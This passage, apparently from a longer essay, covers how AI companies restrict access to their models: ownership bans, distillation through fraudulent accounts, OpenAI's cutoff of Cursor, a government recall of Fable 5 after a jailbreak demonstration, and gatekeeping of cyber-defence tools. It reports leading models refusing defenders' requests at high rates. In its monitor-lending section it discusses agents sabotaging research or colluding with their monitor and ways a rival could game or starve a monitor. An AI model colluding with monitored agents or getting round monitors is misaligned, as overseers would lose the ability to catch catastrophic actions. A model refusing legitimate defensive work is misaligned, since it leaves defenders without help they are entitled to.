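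Anthropic also refuses some customers because of who owns them. In September 2025 it extended its ban on customers in China and other unsupported regions to companies anywhere that are controlled by owners based in those regions, including any in which those owners hold more than 50 per cent, directly or indirectly. Like the American rule on remote access to chips, this lets a supplier decide from company records, without evidence that the customer has done anything wrong. It treats a Chinese-owned game studio and a Chinese-owned AI laboratory in Singapore alike. A company 45 per cent owned by a Chinese investor would pass the ownership test unless Anthropic found some other form of control.

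An AI company that Anthropic refuses to serve can still open accounts under false names. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million of these to MiniMax. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a limit on each account would have caught little. Anthropic linked the accounts using IP addresses, request metadata and information from other companies.

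Anthropic therefore observed the exchanges but had to infer who was behind them and what they were for. The inference seems reasonable, since few people other than a developer would have a use for millions of coordinated exchanges. It is weaker for smaller campaigns, which look more like ordinary customer use. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025.

Fable 5 also has a classifier for suspected distillation. When it flags a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. This is a sensible penalty when the evidence is uncertain, because an honest customer flagged by mistake still gets a good answer, while closing the account would harm that customer far more. But someone trying to copy the model also learns which requests were flagged, and can rephrase them until Fable answers.

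### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI based its best-known refusal of a rival almost entirely on who the rival was. Cursor is a popular programming tool that lets developers choose among models from several companies. In June 2026 SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares, and it completed the purchase in August, as Shah and Kalia (2026) reported for Reuters. A direct competitor of OpenAI then owned a company through which developers were using OpenAI's models.

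On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX it intended to end the contract and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, giving the longest notice the contract allowed. It also refused to give Cursor any future models, including Astra. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It cites as evidence that X, the social network Elon Musk bought in 2022, broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

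Cursor committed neither violation. OpenAI praises its nearly four years of work with Cursor and does not accuse the company of misuse. OpenAI inferred what Cursor might do from who its new owner was and how that owner's other companies had behaved.

Cursor's traffic would have given OpenAI little further evidence of whether Cursor was training on its models' answers. A developer who copies a model by sending it millions of questions creates a pattern that the provider can look for. A company in Cursor's position would not need to send such questions, because its users ask ordinary programming questions all day and it could store the answers for training. The requests would look the same to OpenAI whether or not the answers were stored. SpaceX had a use for such material, because its AI division and Cursor had been jointly training a model for months before the sale, according to Fortune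 (2026).

OpenAI could leave because its contract gave it a limited period to cancel after a change of control. A sale is public and has a definite date, so neither company could dispute that it had happened. Musk's condition on Anthropic's lease of Colossus has no such trigger. OpenAI's clause let it act before any harm occurred, but the clause would also apply to a buyer that intended to obey every term.

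IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) notes that developers can still use OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts after the cutoff. OpenAI's answers would still appear inside SpaceX's software, so OpenAI would depend on SpaceX not to collect them. The loss may also have been too small to change SpaceX's behaviour, because Cursor offers other companies' models and a threat to withdraw access is weaker when the access is easier to replace.

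IDC, a market research firm, argues that the decision makes access to models a means of competing and strengthens Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool. OpenAI's distrust of Musk's companies may be well founded, but it would have had a commercial reason to leave Cursor anyway. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered, and Anthropic would face the same difficulty if SpaceX took back its chips.

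### Lending a rival a safety monitor

Refusing a rival all access to a model also denies it help with safety. A company can have a second AI model monitor its research agents for sabotage or other catastrophic actions. The company's own model may be a poor monitor, since it could share the agents' faults or cooperate with them. Some people who work on AI safety have therefore proposed that AI companies use their models to monitor each other's agents. For example, a model from OpenAI or Google could monitor Anthropic's agents. They also hope this would make it harder for a small group inside one company to misuse its AI to seize power.

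The monitored company would not want to expose its code and its agents' work to a rival, and the company lending the monitor would not want to hand over its weights or let a rival use its model freely. In the proposal, both instead use a secure server run by a third party. The monitored company sends the critical code and the activity to check, and the lender sends the monitor's weights, with instructions to help only with monitoring for catastrophic actions. The monitor then flags anything dangerous.

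The lender still has to know that its rival is using the monitor only for monitoring and not to automate research. It would normally check by reading the rival's requests, which the rival wants to hide. In principle, a cryptographic proof could show that every request concerned monitoring without revealing its contents. But nobody has a practical way to produce such a proof for a large model, and a judgement such as "this is monitoring" is hard to express mathematically.

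Limiting what leaves the server would be simpler. If the monitor may return only "dangerous" or "not dangerous" for each action, and checks a million actions a day, the rival receives at most a million bits a day, or 125 kilobytes. If the answers in MiniMax's 13 million exchanges averaged 500 tokens, or about 2,000 characters, they totaled about 26 gigabytes. Copying that much at 125 kilobytes a day would take more than 500 years.

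A monitor that gives only one-word answers could still help a rival's research. If the rival could write the monitor's instructions, it might define a programming error as a dangerous action and use the monitor to check all its code. The two companies could prevent this by agreeing on instructions that the server would not change and letting a neutral reviewer read a small random sample of the requests. The rival could also train its own monitor on millions of verdicts. That would break the usual ban on training competing models, but a lender that cared mainly about safety might not mind.

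The server can also check only what the rival sends. If the rival left out its riskiest agents, the monitor would raise no alarm about them, so the lender could not treat a lack of alarms as evidence of safety. A rival that trusted its monitor could also let its agents do more work with less human supervision, so the monitor would speed up the rival's capability research as well as make it safer. The lender would have to decide whether it still wanted to help.

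### Recalling a model, or releasing one for good

Access to hosted models can end quickly. At 5.21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order under export control law to stop every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers, presumably because it had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI developers to consider whether they needed controls for establishing users' nationality.

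The order gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that someone had shown officials a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had watched a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model that hundreds of millions of people could use.

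On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a partial return of Mythos 5, according to Fortune (2026). Around 100 American organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Four days later, the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its obligations or circumstances changed.

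In this case, the AI company is the one subject to conditional access. The government depends on Anthropic to report its own problems, and the contractor incident shows that Anthropic can do so only after it has found them. But the government's threat to reimpose controls is believable, because it had just imposed them. According to DW, it also put pressure on OpenAI, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

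If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, it could not have recalled the model. An open-weight release makes a model available to everyone, including rivals and other people the developer would have refused. The developer can attach a licence, as Meta did with Llama 2. That licence forbade users to train other language models on Llama 2's output. But people run the model on their own machines, so Meta had no logs to check for breaches, could not withdraw access, and could enforce the licence only by suing. Recipients can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards.

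Some of the arguments for releasing weights rest on the same facts. Nobody can take the model away from a hospital or a foreign university because of a political dispute, and a defender can use it on confidential code without leaving a record on another company's servers. Researchers can also study the model's internals, which they can't do through an account.

The harm from an open release depends on what attackers could already get. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. If they do, restricting Mythos can only give defenders a head start, whose value depends on how much they repair in that time. By June the members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck.

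### Private gatekeepers and the defenders left outside

The companies decide who may use these abilities, largely by their own rules. A rejected applicant to Anthropic can apply again after seven days, but the programme's rules provide no appeal outside the company. In October Anthropic listed reasons why it might refuse an organisation, including the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or compel the organisation to share them. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. These reasons are defensible, but an applicant can't easily disprove a risk that depends on its country's laws.

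The US government takes part in reviews for the top tier, so Anthropic does not decide alone, but the government is not neutral. A European electricity company that wants the strongest version to test its own grid needs a review by Anthropic in collaboration with a foreign government, which may consider more than the company's security.

Restricted access also leaves out most defenders. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools. Its roughly 200 members at that point were at most one in a thousand of them. Many of those left out also found ordinary models less useful. Axios reported in August that the leading models were refusing defenders' requests at high rates.

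The companies have since tried to widen access. One researcher told the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) that Anthropic's safeguards blocked his work in the morning and its verification programme approved him the same afternoon. He was an early applicant with a track record, so others may have waited longer. The higher tiers remain harder for small firms to reach. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work, such as a redacted report. Independent researchers can't apply for these tiers.

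Organisations that fail the approval test can sometimes get help from approved ones. Under Anthropic's rules, an approved security firm can run the model for a client, provided that the firm's own staff review the results and the client never uses the model directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a service that lets Anthropic's large business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5, and $35 million in credits for work on open-source software. Restricting a model to one job in this way is easier to enforce than a promise about how the model will be used, because the customer cannot give it other instructions.

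The price has fallen too, from $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2. For a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, getting approved may now be a smaller obstacle than finding time to fix every flaw the model finds. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from business and government, might be best placed to run its larger cybersecurity projects in the medium term, but the company still decides who gets access.
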